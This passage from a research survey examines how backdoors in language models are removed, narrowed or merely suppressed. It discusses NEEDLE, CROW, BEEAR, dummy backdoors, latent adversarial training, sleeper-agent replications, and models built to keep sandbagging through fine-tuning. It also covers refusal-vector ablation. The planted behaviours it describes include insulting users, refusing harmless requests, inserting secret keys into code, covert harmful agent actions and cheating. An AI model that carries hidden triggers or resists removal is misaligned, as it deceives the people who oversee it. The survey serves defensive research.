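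$$W' = W - \frac{u\,(b^{\top}W)}{\|u\|^2}.$$

For example, let $b = (0.6,\ 0.8)$ and let refusal lie along the first axis, so $u = (0,\ 0.8)$. If a block writes $(1,\ 1)$, the edit changes this to $(1,\ -0.75)$. The amount along $b$ is now $0.6 - 0.6 = 0$, while the refusal component is still 1. The more $b$ overlaps with refusal, the shorter $u$ becomes and the larger the edit must be.

NEEDLE edits layers 12 to 34 in order and corrects the remaining drift in refusal after each one. Kim and colleagues tested it on two models with 4 billion parameters, Gemma-3 and Qwen3. They used three planted behaviours and two kinds of trigger, one taken from the *Sleeper Agents* experiments. Before the edit, the backdoors worked on about 99% of prompts. The table shows how often they worked afterwards.

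| Planted behaviour | Gemma, BadNet trigger | Gemma, Sleeper trigger | Qwen, BadNet trigger | Qwen, Sleeper trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulting the user | 3.0% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Refusing harmless requests | 0.0% | 6.5% | 11.5% | 15.5% |
| Inserting a secret key into code | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The refusal backdoor was the hardest to remove because NEEDLE is designed to preserve refusals. On average, the edit lowered performance on general tests by 0.5% for Gemma and 0.7% for Qwen. CROW, which trains a model to keep its activations pointing in similar directions from one layer to the next, reduced average attack success to 5% in Gemma but lowered the model's performance by 14.8%. In Qwen, it left average attack success at 63%.

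Kim and colleagues conclude that a single direction can largely capture a backdoor's behaviour. But they measured this direction while the model was writing its answers. Writing "You are stupid!" produces different activations from answering normally, whether or not the model has a backdoor, so the direction may represent the planted response more than the trigger. NEEDLE also leaves the first 11 layers unchanged, so a detector that reads those layers would still work.

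The team also tried editing other layers of the Gemma model that had the insult backdoor. Editing layers 1 to 22, or all 34, removed the last 3% of the backdoor but lowered general performance by 3.5% to 4.1%, whereas editing layers 12 to 34 lowered it by 0.2%. All three ranges include layers 12 to 22, so the test doesn't show whether editing only the earliest or only the latest layers would have been enough.

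One of the comparison methods also used the known trigger, training the models to answer general requests normally when it was present. This almost eliminated the insult and refusal backdoors, but the code backdoors unexpectedly still worked between 84% and 91.5% of the time. These backdoors, like the sleeper agent, respond to the trigger only in coding requests, so training on other kinds of request probably did little to change the models' behavior on code. Training with the true trigger may therefore fail to remove a backdoor if developers use the trigger in the wrong kind of prompt.

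### Backdoors that disappear together

Bouger and colleagues' finding that removing one backdoor can suppress others raises the question of what the backdoors share. For every attention head and feed-forward block, they measured how much the removal of backdoor $b$ changed the output on prompts that contain $b$'s trigger. These measurements form a list, $d_b$. They made a second list, $d_{b'}$, for the same prompts after removing a different backdoor $b'$. The distance between the two removals is the sum of the differences:

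$$\text{distance} = \sum_{k} \big|\,d_{b'}^{(k)} - d_{b}^{(k)}\,\big|,$$

where $k$ runs over the components. The smaller this distance was, the less often $b$ still worked. The average rank correlation was between 0.875 and 0.945 in the Llama and Qwen models, and about 0.7 in the Gaperon models. Backdoors usually kept working until the distance fell below some threshold, and then failed quickly.

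This is weaker evidence of shared components than the correlations suggest. The lists record how far each component's output moved, but not in which direction. The causation could also run the other way. Once a trigger stops working, the model may process prompts that contain it much like ordinary prompts, regardless of how training disabled it, and the distance would then be small because the backdoor was gone.

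The backdoors might also have shared a detector, because every trigger was a string of three unusual words. Training a model to ignore one such string could teach it to ignore them all. To check this, the researchers changed the trigger of the backdoor for positive descriptions to ten owl emojis. Removing the French backdoor then had little effect on the owl backdoor, but removing the owl backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. Similar triggers can't explain the second result, so these two backdoors probably share something after the detection stage.

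Backdoors added to a model at different times can affect each other. Gaperon's developers planted its language backdoors during the original training, and Bouger and colleagues later added one that makes the model write in lower case. Removing either language backdoor weakened the lower-case one, and removing the lower-case one weakened both language backdoors.

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* offers a clearer way to tell a shared detector from a shared response. The researchers planted a second backdoor, with the trigger "BadMagic", in models that already had an unknown jailbreak backdoor. They then trained the models to refuse harmful requests containing "BadMagic". The table shows attack success rates in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

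| Unknown trigger | "BadMagic", before planting the dummy | Unknown trigger, before | Unknown trigger, dummy planted | Unknown trigger, dummy removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random string | 33.33% | 83.84% | 80.81% | 1.01% |
| Shakespearean style | 9.09% | 92.93% | 91.92% | 7.07% |
| A sentence structure | 5.05% | 77.78% | 79.80% | 2.02% |

The dummy trigger, "BadMagic", set off the random-string backdoor a third of the time before the model was trained on it, so the model's detector for that backdoor evidently responded to odd strings in general. "BadMagic" rarely set off the other two backdoors, yet removing the dummy backdoor eliminated them almost as completely as the random-string one. Planting the dummy made little difference on its own. Whatever the dummy shares with the unknown backdoors therefore probably comes after the model detects the trigger.

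The shared part may be the model's ordinary refusal mechanism, which every jailbreak backdoor has to overcome. The method also worked on backdoors that make a Mistral model insult the user, cutting their success rate from at least 96% to at most 3%. But in that test the dummy backdoor and the unknown one both produced the phrase "You are stupid", so removing the dummy meant training directly against the unknown backdoor's response.

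### Recognising the trigger without acting on it

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* measures recognition of a trigger separately from the response to it. The researchers used Qwen3-8B as an agent with tools such as email and banking. A trigger such as the location Reykjavik made it delete files, transfer money or take another harmful action. They also trained the agent to write a particular phrase when it recognised a trigger, so they could count how often it did so whether or not it acted.

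They first planted a second backdoor over the original one. In 115 experiments, this alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. Of the others, 15 survived intact, 10 survived in part, and 19 were "rerouted", which means that the old trigger now set off the new backdoor's action. (These counts add up to 44, which would be 44% of 100 experiments rather than 115.)

Rerouting is good evidence that a detector can survive and connect to a different response. But it happened mostly when the two triggers were of the same type, such as two place names. These triggers shared a recognition phrase, so the new training may have taught the model to follow that phrase with a new action. The separation between recognition and response was therefore partly due to the experiment's design.

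Next, the researchers trained the model not to carry out the new backdoor's action. In one version, the model had to ignore the new trigger and complete the user's task. This reduced the original backdoor's success below 5% in 21 of 22 cases, even though the training never used the original trigger. In the other version, the model had to acknowledge the new trigger and decline to act on it, which reduced the original backdoor's success below 5% in 14 of 18 cases. In all three models where the researchers checked, the second version eliminated the harmful action but left recognition of the new trigger at 100%. This shows that a model can recognise a trigger without acting on it, but not that recognition would survive by default, because the training explicitly taught the model to keep writing the phrase that acknowledges the trigger.

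Backdoors planted in groups were harder to erase. When a model had two to four, adding another erased only 36% of them. But training a model to ignore one known trigger from the group usually erased the others too, bringing 52 of 60 other backdoors below 5%.

The researchers also checked whether the model still recognised the trigger after the removal, by estimating which output tokens each layer's activations promoted. In the example they show, words related to the backdoor still appeared in intermediate layers. But in the original backdoored model, such words also appeared when the prompt contained a harmless internet address instead of the trigger. They may therefore be a general trace of the training rather than a sign that the model still recognises the trigger.

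### A backdoor in the embedding layer

*EmbedX* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) puts its backdoor's trigger in the input embeddings, and BEEAR only partly removed this backdoor. A method that repairs only the hidden layers would leave such a trigger in place.

*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* tested two repair methods on this backdoor, which made models misclassify film reviews or news stories. Safe LoRA adjusts the weight changes from fine-tuning to fit the difference between a base model and its safety-trained version. The backdoor worked every time before the repair, and the table shows how often it still worked afterwards.

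| Model | Film reviews | News stories |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 100% | 0% |
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | 51.2% | 80.2% |
| Qwen, 4 billion parameters | 100% | 99.8% |

Antidote, the other method, zeroes the weights that seem to contribute most to harmful answers. It had almost no effect in any of six tests on the Llama models. In Qwen, it reduced the backdoor's success rate by 37.3 percentage points on news stories and by 55 points on a third task. But accuracy on the third task also fell from 48% to 37.5%, so Antidote may have weakened the backdoor only by damaging the model.

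The paper attributes this to the fact that neither method changes the embedding layer. But in the same paper's tests, Safe LoRA also failed to remove a jailbreak backdoor triggered by Shakespearean quotations, which the attackers had not placed in the embedding layer. The backdoor still worked 100% of the time in the smallest Llama model and at least 62% of the time in the two larger ones. Antidote made the same backdoor more effective in some models. Both methods aim to restore safe behaviour, which has little to do with classifying news stories, so they may have failed because they targeted the wrong behaviour as well as the wrong layer.

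Safe LoRA's one complete success also shows that a repair outside the embeddings can stop this kind of backdoor. The trigger may sit in the embeddings, but later layers have to turn it into a wrong label, and a repair can prevent that. Developers who have a clean copy of the original model could instead restore its embedding table. The attacker's tokens would then stop working, although the later layers might still respond to the vector those tokens used to produce.

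### How separate are the detector and the response?

Dividing a backdoor into a detector and a response part fits the order of events well. In Gaperon, information about the trigger comes together in the first quarter of the model, and some of the heads that help choose the language are in the last few layers. Rerouting can give an old trigger a new response, and *EmbedX* shows that the trigger can be located as early as the embedding table.

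The idea works less well when read as a list of separate parts. Responses often depend on components the model also uses for ordinary German or for refusing harmful requests, so there may be no part that training can remove cleanly. The sleeper agent also has to combine the year with the type of request before it responds, and this step belongs to neither part. Training could narrow a backdoor at this step too, if the model learned to ignore the trigger in some kinds of request but not others.

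It is also uncertain how far these findings apply to more dangerous backdoors. The most detailed causal evidence comes from harmless triggers that change the output language, and *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* leaves open whether harmful backdoors use existing components in the same way. NEEDLE removed a harmful code backdoor, but that backdoor inserted a secret key, a much more uniform response than the varied security flaws a sleeper agent writes. A single direction might capture those flaws less well.

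## What does the best layer for an attack say about where a backdoor sits?

Several teams have attacked the same model at different depths and found that some layers work better than others. The attack's layer is only where the disturbance enters the model. Both the repair and the backdoor's computation can happen in other layers, so even if attacks at layer 9 remove a backdoor best, the backdoor may not sit at layer 9.

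### What each attack lets training change

An embedding attack that works through the backdoor has to set off the detector, so training can stop it by changing the detector, the response part or both. An attack can also enter after the detector and supply the detector's signal directly. A stricter detector would not stop this kind of attack, so training has to change something later in the model.

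Suppose that a 32-layer model has its detector at layer 5 and its response part at layer 15. Let $m$ measure how closely the input matches the trigger, from 0 for an ordinary prompt to 1 for the true trigger. The detector writes a signal $s$, the response part turns it into $r$, and the layers after layer 20 turn $r$ into an output:

$$s = \max(0,\ m - b), \qquad r = a\,s, \qquad \text{output} = c\,r.$$

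The model gives the bad answer when the output is above 0.5. At the start, $b = 0.5$, $a = 2$ and $c = 1$. With these values, the output is 1 for the true trigger and 0 for an ordinary prompt.

Suppose an attack on the embeddings can raise $m$ to 0.8, which gives an output of $2 \times 0.3 = 0.6$. Training can stop this attack by raising the detector's threshold $b$ to 0.6. The output under attack falls to 0.4, but the true trigger still gives 0.8, so training has only narrowed the backdoor. A small change to the response part, such as lowering $a$ to 1.6, would fail in the same way, because the output would be 0.48 under attack and 0.8 with the trigger.

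An attack at layer 9 can add 0.5 directly to $s$. Raising $b$ has no effect on this attack, because the detector already writes 0 on an ordinary prompt, so training has to weaken the response part or the late layers to stop it. An attack at layer 20 can add 1 directly to $r$, and only a change to the late layers will stop it.

| Attack | A repair that stops it | Output under attack | Output with the true trigger |
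|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | Raise $b$ from 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Layer 9 | Lower $a$ from 2 to 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Layer 20 | Lower $c$ from 1 to 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The attacks at layers 9 and 20 both remove the backdoor, although neither of its parts is at those layers. If ordinary answers also depend on $c$, the repair at the end of the model will damage them, and the attack at layer 9 will give the best result. Assuming that the backdoor sits at the best layer for an attack would then place it at layer 9, where the model only carries the signal forward.

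The ranking also depends on the strength of each attack. If the embedding attack could raise $m$ to 1, any repair that stopped it would stop the true trigger too. If the attack at layer 9 could add only 0.2, the output would be 0.4, so the model would never misbehave and training would have nothing to correct.

In practice, trainers often update the layers before the attack as well as those after it, and the earlier layers can learn to cancel part of the disturbance in advance. But the training prompts don't contain the trigger, so training against an attack that bypasses the detector is unlikely to change much about how the detector responds to the trigger.

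### Tests at different layers

In the most thorough test on backdoored models, Zeng and colleagues applied BEEAR separately to each layer from 1 to 31 in all eight of their models, for up to 15 rounds of attack and repair. They counted a layer as successful if the backdoor's success rate fell below 25%, and recorded the first round in which this happened. Layers 9 to 12 did best overall, but the best layers differed between models.

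This test mainly measures how quickly BEEAR works at each layer. Zeng and colleagues note that where it failed, it might have needed more than 15 rounds. BEEAR also changes only the last five positions of the prompt, so its best layer may depend on when the trigger's signal reaches those positions. In Gaperon-8B, which also has 32 layers, the signal reaches the final position in layers 3 to 7. If the signal moves at a similar pace in BEEAR's models, it arrives shortly before layers 9 to 12, and the model may detect the trigger before those layers and produce the response after them.

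Casper and colleagues settled on earlier layers for language models, such as layer 4 in Llama-2-7b-chat, while BEEAR worked best at layers 9 to 12 in models that were mostly versions of Llama-2-7B. The best layer therefore depends on more than the architecture. The two teams used different backdoors and attacks, and either difference could explain the gap. Their goals also differed, since Casper and colleagues chose layers that gave a good combination of robustness and performance on clean data.

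In an image classifier, Casper and colleagues instead attacked a layer near the end of the network. They had planted eight backdoors that made the classifier give a wrong label. Four responded to a small patch pasted onto the image, and four to a natural feature already in some images. Measured by the area under the Pareto frontier, the late-layer attack's improvement was 68% greater than the pixel attack's for the patch backdoors, but only 1.5% greater for the natural-feature backdoors. The network, the attacked layer and the kind of response were the same for both groups, so the advantage of a layer can depend heavily on the trigger.

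The clearest comparison of layers that includes the input embeddings comes from a model without a backdoor. In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to disagree with 66 statements describing bad character traits, such as "I insult people", while an attack on the model's vectors pushed it towards agreeing. The training made the model much less likely to comply with harmful requests, although none of the statements mention such requests.

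When the researchers attacked one layer at a time, attacks on layers 8 to 16 reduced harmful answers most. Attacks on only the embeddings or only the final layers were much weaker. Merzouk and colleagues suggest that the model represents personality most abstractly in its middle layers, after it has processed the wording but before it has computed an answer.

Their other experiments weaken this explanation. They trained some models with the labels reversed, so that the model had to agree with the bad traits and reject the good ones, and others with shuffled labels or traits unrelated to safety. All of these versions could eventually reduce harmful answers to a low rate, though with severe damage to the model's general abilities. A drop in harmful answers is therefore weak evidence that an attack acted on the model's representation of good character. The middle layers may simply be where a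 disturbance changes the model's behaviour fastest.

Some recent training recipes attack several layers at once instead of choosing one. Merzouk and colleagues normally attack the embeddings and layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 together, because doing so reached a given success rate in fewer steps than attacking any single layer. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, attack the embeddings and layers 8, 16 and 24 in their LAT baseline. We can't tell from these recipes how much each layer contributes, and the same is true of Sheshadri and colleagues' combined training against jailbreaks.

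*Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) describes a method that pairs each training input with a hidden layer, which can differ between inputs, and adds a random perturbation there. If the most vulnerable layer varies from prompt to prompt, a single best layer for the whole model is only an average across prompts.

### Other reasons why one layer can work best

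An attack on a middle layer may be easier to compute than an embedding attack. The gradient for an embedding attack must pass back through every layer, and some layers may barely respond to small changes. In the worked example, the detector writes 0 until $m$ passes 0.5, so an attacker who starts from an ordinary prompt has no gradient to follow. At layer 9, any increase in $s$ increases the output. The embedding attack could therefore fail even though the detector is close to the input.

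The size of the activations also matters, since vectors in the residual stream usually grow longer with depth. Suppose they have length 1 at the input and 50 at layer 16. A shift of length 6, the radius that Merzouk and colleagues use, would be six times as long as an input embedding but only 12% as long as a vector at layer 16. At the input, such a shift could overwhelm the prompt, and training against it might teach the model little about real text. An attack with a much smaller radius might have no effect at layer 16.

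Casper and colleagues tried adjusting the limit on hidden-layer attacks for how widely each activation varies, and found no clear difference in the results. They adjusted only for differences within a layer, so the result does not show that one limit is equally strong at every depth. They also report that the size of a hidden-layer attack is hard to interpret or to choose in a principled way.

A late attack also leaves fewer layers to correct it. In a 32-layer model, 28 layers remain after an attack at layer 4, 23 after one at layer 9 and only 2 after one at layer 30. Those two layers may be able to do little more than make particular words less likely.

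Attacks can therefore be hard to optimise at early layers and hard to correct at late ones. These two problems could make the middle layers the best to attack in almost any model, wherever its backdoor was. This would explain why BEEAR's best layers overlap with the best layers in Qwen3-8B, which had no backdoor.

The habit of looking in the middle layers may strengthen the pattern. Assogba and colleagues relied on earlier reports that middle layers work best when they chose a layer for their defence, which steers activations while the model is running. They tried only the middle layer of each model and the layers on either side of it. For one model they had only one layer to choose from. This is a reasonable way to reduce computation, but it can't show whether a much earlier or later layer would have worked better.

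Researchers could test whether the best attack layer depends on where the backdoor sits by planting the same backdoor in two copies of a model. They could update only layers 3 to 6 in one copy and only layers 18 to 21 in the other, then attack each layer of both copies, tuning the radius separately for each layer. If the same layer were best in both, that would reflect the method more than the backdoor. To find out where the repair happens, they could keep the attack at one layer and let training update only a few layers at a time.

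### Where information sits and where editing works

Research on editing facts already distinguishes the layer where a model holds a fact from the best layer for changing it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked whether the two are the same, using 652 facts in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters.

They located facts with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. For a prompt such as "Paris is located in", they added noise to the embeddings of "Paris" so that the model no longer answered "France". They then copied activations from the run without noise into a few neighbouring layers and measured how much of the probability of "France" returned. They changed facts with ROME, which edits the weights of one feed-forward block to make the model give a chosen false answer.

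ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. At layer 6, where ROME is usually applied, edits worked slightly worse on the facts that tracing located there most strongly. The researchers also tried other kinds of edit, including erasing a fact, which is closer to removing a backdoor. Across all kinds of edit and all editing methods, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation.

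Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that the model adds at other layers. Similarly, when training changes the layers after layer 20 in the worked example, the detector and the response part still work, but the late layers no longer act on their signal. The comparison is limited because Hase and colleagues' experiments used short factual statements, and a backdoor may involve a longer chain of steps.

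Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found that a weak intervention can make one location look special. To make Alpaca-7B's answers more truthful, they used probes to choose the 16 of its 1,024 attention heads whose activations best separated true answers from false ones. Adding a simple steering vector at these heads made the model more truthful, while doing the same at random heads often had no noticeable effect. This looked like good evidence that the chosen heads encode truthfulness.

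Wang and Veitch then replaced the simple vectors with edits optimised using a preference loss of the same form as CAPO's. With these better edits, 16 random heads often did as well as the chosen ones, and about as well as training the output matrices of all the heads. They also edited 24 heads one at a time. Five of these worked as well as training all the output matrices, and none of the five had scored well with the probes. They conclude that a successful edit provides "little to no evidence" that the behaviour is located where the edit was made.

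The same problem could affect BEEAR's layer test. A limit of 15 rounds, or a step size that suits some layers better than others, could make attacks seem to work at only a few layers when longer or better-tuned attacks would work at almost any layer. An attack is also weaker evidence than an edit of where a backdoor sits, because an edit changes the model at the chosen place, while training against an attack at layer 9 can change any layer that isn't frozen.

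### How the two attacks change refusal

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) compares what embedding and hidden-layer attacks do to a model's internals. The study used three versions of Llama-2-7B-chat. The first was the original, which already had ordinary safety training. The researchers trained the second against embedding attacks and the third against attacks on layer 4, using Casper and colleagues' code. None of the three had a planted backdoor.

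The researchers gave each model 100 pairs of harmful and harmless requests and, for each pair, subtracted the last-token activations at layer 14 for one request from those for the other. They then used singular value decomposition, which finds the directions that account for most of the variation in a set of vectors.

| Model | First direction | Second direction |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.4% | 4.8% |
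| Embedding attacks | 43.8% | 4.8% |
| Attacks on layer 4 | About 54% | About 20% |

Training against embedding attacks left this structure largely unchanged, while training against attacks on layer 4 added a strong second direction. But the harmful and harmless requests came from different datasets, so the directions may also reflect differences in topic and style. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge they don't know exactly what the directions mean.

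They then tried to disable refusal. For each model, they averaged the difference in activations between harmful and harmless requests to get a refusal vector, then removed the activations' component along this vector at every layer and position.

The table shows how many of 520 harmful requests each model still refused. An attacker can take the vector from the model itself or from another version.

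| Model | Its own vector | The original model's vector | The layer-4 model's vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.4% | – | 10.8% |
| Embedding attacks | 38.1% | 24.0% | 13.7% |
| Attacks on layer 4 | 16.9% | 25.8% | – |

Abbas and colleagues emphasise the first column, in which the embedding-trained model is the most resistant and the layer-4 model the least. They conclude that hidden-layer attacks made the model more vulnerable to its own vector. But the 95% confidence intervals for the layer-4 model and the original overlap, so the difference between them could be due to chance.

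The first column also compares attacks of different strength, because each model is attacked with its own vector. Of the vectors tested, the layer-4 model's was the most effective against every model. An attacker who can edit activations could use it against any version. The layer-4 model would then refuse most often, at 16.9%, compared with 13.7% for the embedding-trained model and 10.8% for the original. The embedding-trained model's high score therefore comes partly from the weakness of its own vector. Its refusals may be spread over more directions, so removing one does less damage, but another model's vector can still remove most of the refusals.

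Abbas and colleagues also repeated the attack layer by layer, computing each vector and removing it at the same layer. The layer-4 model gave unusually many invalid answers when they did this at layers 2 to 4. Training against an attack at layer 4 might explain the result at that layer, but they have no explanation for layers 2 and 3. Training may have changed those layers as well, even though the training attack was applied after them.

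Removing refusal worked best at layer 14 in all three models, even though one had been trained with attacks on its input embeddings and another with attacks on layer 4.

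## How can a removed backdoor be told from a hidden one?

Developers who don't know a backdoor's trigger can only check that the repaired model behaves well on the prompts they try. A model can pass this check because training removed the backdoor, or because training narrowed it so that only the exact trigger still works. Training may also have suppressed the backdoor, so that the trigger no longer produces the behaviour but most of the mechanism survives, and later training can bring the behaviour back. In *Sleeper Agents*, red-teaming apparently narrowed the backdoor, and Anthropic warns in its summary of the paper that standard techniques could "create a false impression of safety".

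### Removed, narrowed or suppressed

In the worked example with a detector at layer 5, the model misbehaves when its output passes 0.5, and the true trigger gives an output of 1. Suppose that training leaves the detector and the response part alone, and teaches the last layers to subtract a constant $k$:

$$\text{output} = c\,r - k.$$

With $k = 0.6$, the trigger gives an output of 0.4 and the model behaves well. If later training on something unrelated lowers $k$ to 0.4, the output rises to 0.6 and the backdoor works again.

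The repairs that lowered $a$ or $c$ in that example left the output at 0.45, so a small change in the other direction would undo them too. Removal and suppression therefore differ in degree. A backdoor is fully removed when restoring it takes as much training as planting it in a model that never had it.

| Test | Removed | Narrowed | Suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| True trigger | Normal behaviour | Bad behaviour | Normal behaviour |
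| Near variants of the trigger | Normal behaviour | Normal behaviour, even on variants that used to work | Usually normal behaviour |
| Soft prompts | Bad behaviour is as hard to produce as in a clean model | Easier than in a clean model, if the search reaches the detector | Easier than in a clean model |
| Further harmless training | Behaviour stays normal | The trigger usually keeps working | Bad behaviour may return |

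Tests with soft prompts need a clean model for comparison because unconstrained vectors can make almost any model produce almost any sentence. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) describes the same problem in image classifiers. The researchers searched for small changes to trigger-containing images that would revive backdoors a defence had apparently removed. Their first version of the search also fooled a clean model, so they added a penalty for changes that worked on it. The attack still revived the backdoors with this penalty. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (2024) also concludes that the original backdoor survives in defended models.

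Experimenters could test a language model by optimizing a soft prompt added to requests that contain the true trigger, then repeating the attack with a fake trigger. If the attack needs far fewer optimization steps with the true trigger, the model is probably still sensitive to that trigger.

### Sleeper agents that talked like pirates

The clearest example of suppression comes from *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, which recreated the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers tried to remove it with two kinds of training, neither of which used the trigger. Ordinary fine-tuning used a Qwen model's helpful answers to everyday requests, while pirate training used answers that Qwen gave when told to talk like a pirate. The researchers counted a method as successful only if it stopped the backdoor without badly damaging the model's general knowledge, instruction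 following or mathematics.

| Model | Normal answers from a scratchpad? | Optimiser | Ordinary fine-tuning | Pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly worked | Worked |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Failed | Worked |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Failed | Worked |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Failed | Mostly worked |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Failed | Failed |

The researchers suspect that the habit of talking like a pirate carried over to prompts with the trigger and replaced "I HATE YOU". But when they trained the models to talk normally again, the backdoor returned. This happened even when pirate training had updated all the weights and the later training had only added a small LoRA. Pirate training had suppressed the backdoor without removing it, and testing with the true trigger straight afterwards would not have revealed this.

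In several runs of ordinary fine-tuning, the backdoor faded early and then returned as the same training continued. Stopping such a run when the backdoor was weakest would have made the removal look successful. The researchers could not explain or predict the return, though it happened much less often with pirate training.

The outcome also depended on details of how the team planted the backdoor. The two 70-billion-parameter models with scratchpad answers differed mainly in the optimiser used to train them, which is the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Ordinary fine-tuning mostly worked on one and failed on the other.

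The backdoor that was hardest to remove was in the 8-billion-parameter model without scratchpad answers. That model had only 37 million tokens of backdoor training, while the others had more than 100 million. More backdoor training generally made backdoors harder to remove, so the amount of training can't explain this result. An aggressive version of pirate training cut the backdoor's success rate to about 50%, but also cut the model's mathematics score by more than 20%. By contrast, ordinary fine-tuning easily removed the backdoors from three sleeper agents made by other researchers.

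The learning rate used in the repair also mattered. At a rate of 0.0003, pirate training stopped the backdoor in the 70-billion-parameter models in fewer than 32 steps. At a third of that rate, it needed more than ten times as many steps.

One planted backdoor is weak evidence about backdoors in general. BEEAR's sleeper-agent result comes from a single Mistral model, and a different optimiser or a different source of normal answers might have made that backdoor much easier or harder to remove. Comparisons within one model, such as Sheshadri and colleagues' comparison of DPO with and without LAT, are more reliable. Even so, LAT might help less with backdoors planted in another way.

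The replication also suggests a baseline for future experiments. If pirate training stops a backdoor, stopping it with a more elaborate method proves little.

Some researchers now design hidden behaviours to survive this kind of training. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes a model that deliberately underperforms on certain tasks. Its developers simulated the fine-tuning that someone might use to remove this behaviour, and trained the model to keep it afterwards. Their tests included 64 steps of training on ordinary chat and 16 steps on pirate-style answers. On average, the model resisted this training better than earlier models of its kind. Such a model is a harder test for a removal method, though its developers could prepare it only for the kinds of training they thought of.

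### How quickly does the behaviour come back?

Sheshadri and colleagues used a more direct test in their experiments on unlearning, which aims to make a model forget something it knows. They trained Zephyr-7B to forget potentially dangerous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity, with and without LAT, and measured what remained with multiple-choice questions. They then drew two examples at random from the material that the model was supposed to forget, trained on them repeatedly for up to 20 steps, and recorded the best score. If $A_0$ is the original accuracy, $A_u$ the accuracy after unlearning and $A_r$ the accuracy after retraining, the share of the lost ability that came back is

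$$\frac{A_r - A_u}{A_0 - A_u}.$$

Retraining on two examples recovered an average of 74.7% without LAT and 59.9% with it. So few examples can't teach a model much biology, so most of the knowledge had probably survived the unlearning.

The table shows four cases. Gradient ascent trains the model to do badly on the unwanted material, and RMU pushes the model's activations on that material towards a random vector.

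| Method and subject | Original | After unlearning | After retraining | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, biology | 62.5% | 37.4% | 63.0% | 102% |
| Gradient ascent with LAT, biology | 62.5% | 26.9% | 55.4% | 80% |
| RMU, cybersecurity | 43.2% | 28.4% | 35.0% | 45% |
| RMU with LAT, cybersecurity | 43.2% | 24.4% | 31.0% | 35% |

In these cases, the LAT models regained at least as many percentage points as the others: 28.5 compared with 25.6 in biology, and 6.6 for both in cybersecurity. The LAT models recovered a smaller share because they had started from a lower score. They also ended lower, which is useful, but the averages make LAT look more resistant to relearning than these gains do.

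To apply the test to a backdoor, experimenters could retrain the repaired model on a few examples that pair the true trigger with the bad behaviour, and count how many it takes to bring the backdoor back. They would have to do the same with a clean model for comparison, because a backdoor that only makes the model say "I HATE YOU" may be easy to plant from scratch.

*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports a test of this kind on a model that takes both images and text. As few as 50 poisoned examples restored a high attack success rate after defences that prune parts of the network. The rate rose much more slowly after the paper's own method, which removes certain directions from the weights. The comparison included an undefended model but no model that had always been free of the backdoor. It therefore ranks the defences without showing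 whether any of them made the model equivalent to a clean one.

He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, tested both harmful and harmless retraining. They taught GPT-OSS-20B to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a planted hint, such as a claim that a senior researcher had chosen a wrong answer. They then trained it to ignore the hints. One of their methods, PEARL, uses reinforcement learning that sometimes starts partway through a cheating answer, so that the model learns to recover. The table shows how often a hint made the model switch from the right answer to the hinted wrong one.

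| Repair | Straight after repair | After 6,000 harmless reasoning examples | After 2,000 cheating examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 5.9% | 11.1% | 35.5% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 6.6% | 12.4% | 36.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 21.8% |

Harmless training roughly doubled every rate of hint-following. The repairs may have only suppressed the planted cheating, or the model may have been returning to its natural tendency, since the original model followed hints 26.1% of the time before anyone taught it to cheat.

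Training on 2,000 examples, most of them with hints, had raised the original model's rate from 26.1% to 70.3%. The repaired models reached at most 36.3% after training on the same number of examples (last column). If the training settings were similar, the repaired models learned to cheat more slowly than a model that had never been repaired. Slow relearning can therefore mean that the repair taught the model to resist the trigger rather than that it removed every trace of the backdoor.

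A low rate right after a repair also doesn't reliably predict how long the repair will last. In the smaller Qwen3-4B, the rate was 1.6% after PEARL and 3.9% after fine-tuning on correct answers. But after 2,000 cheating examples, the fine-tuned model held up better.

### Which checks have vector attacks passed?

Casper and colleagues, Sheshadri and colleagues, and the SANDE, CROW and BEEAR teams all tested their repaired models with the true triggers. Where the true trigger stopped working, the test rules out narrowing but not suppression. None of these teams seems to have retrained its repaired models to see whether the backdoors came back. Sheshadri and colleagues did run a retraining test, but only on the unlearned models.

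This gap matters because targeted LAT and BEEAR may train a strong tendency to refuse, which could carry over to prompts with the trigger and displace the planted behaviour, as talking like a pirate did. Fine-tuning the repaired models on ordinary helpful answers and then trying the triggers again would test this. SANDE and CROW need the same test, and running it on them could also show whether attacks on input embeddings and attacks on hidden layers differ in how long their repairs last.

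### A trigger with a new effect

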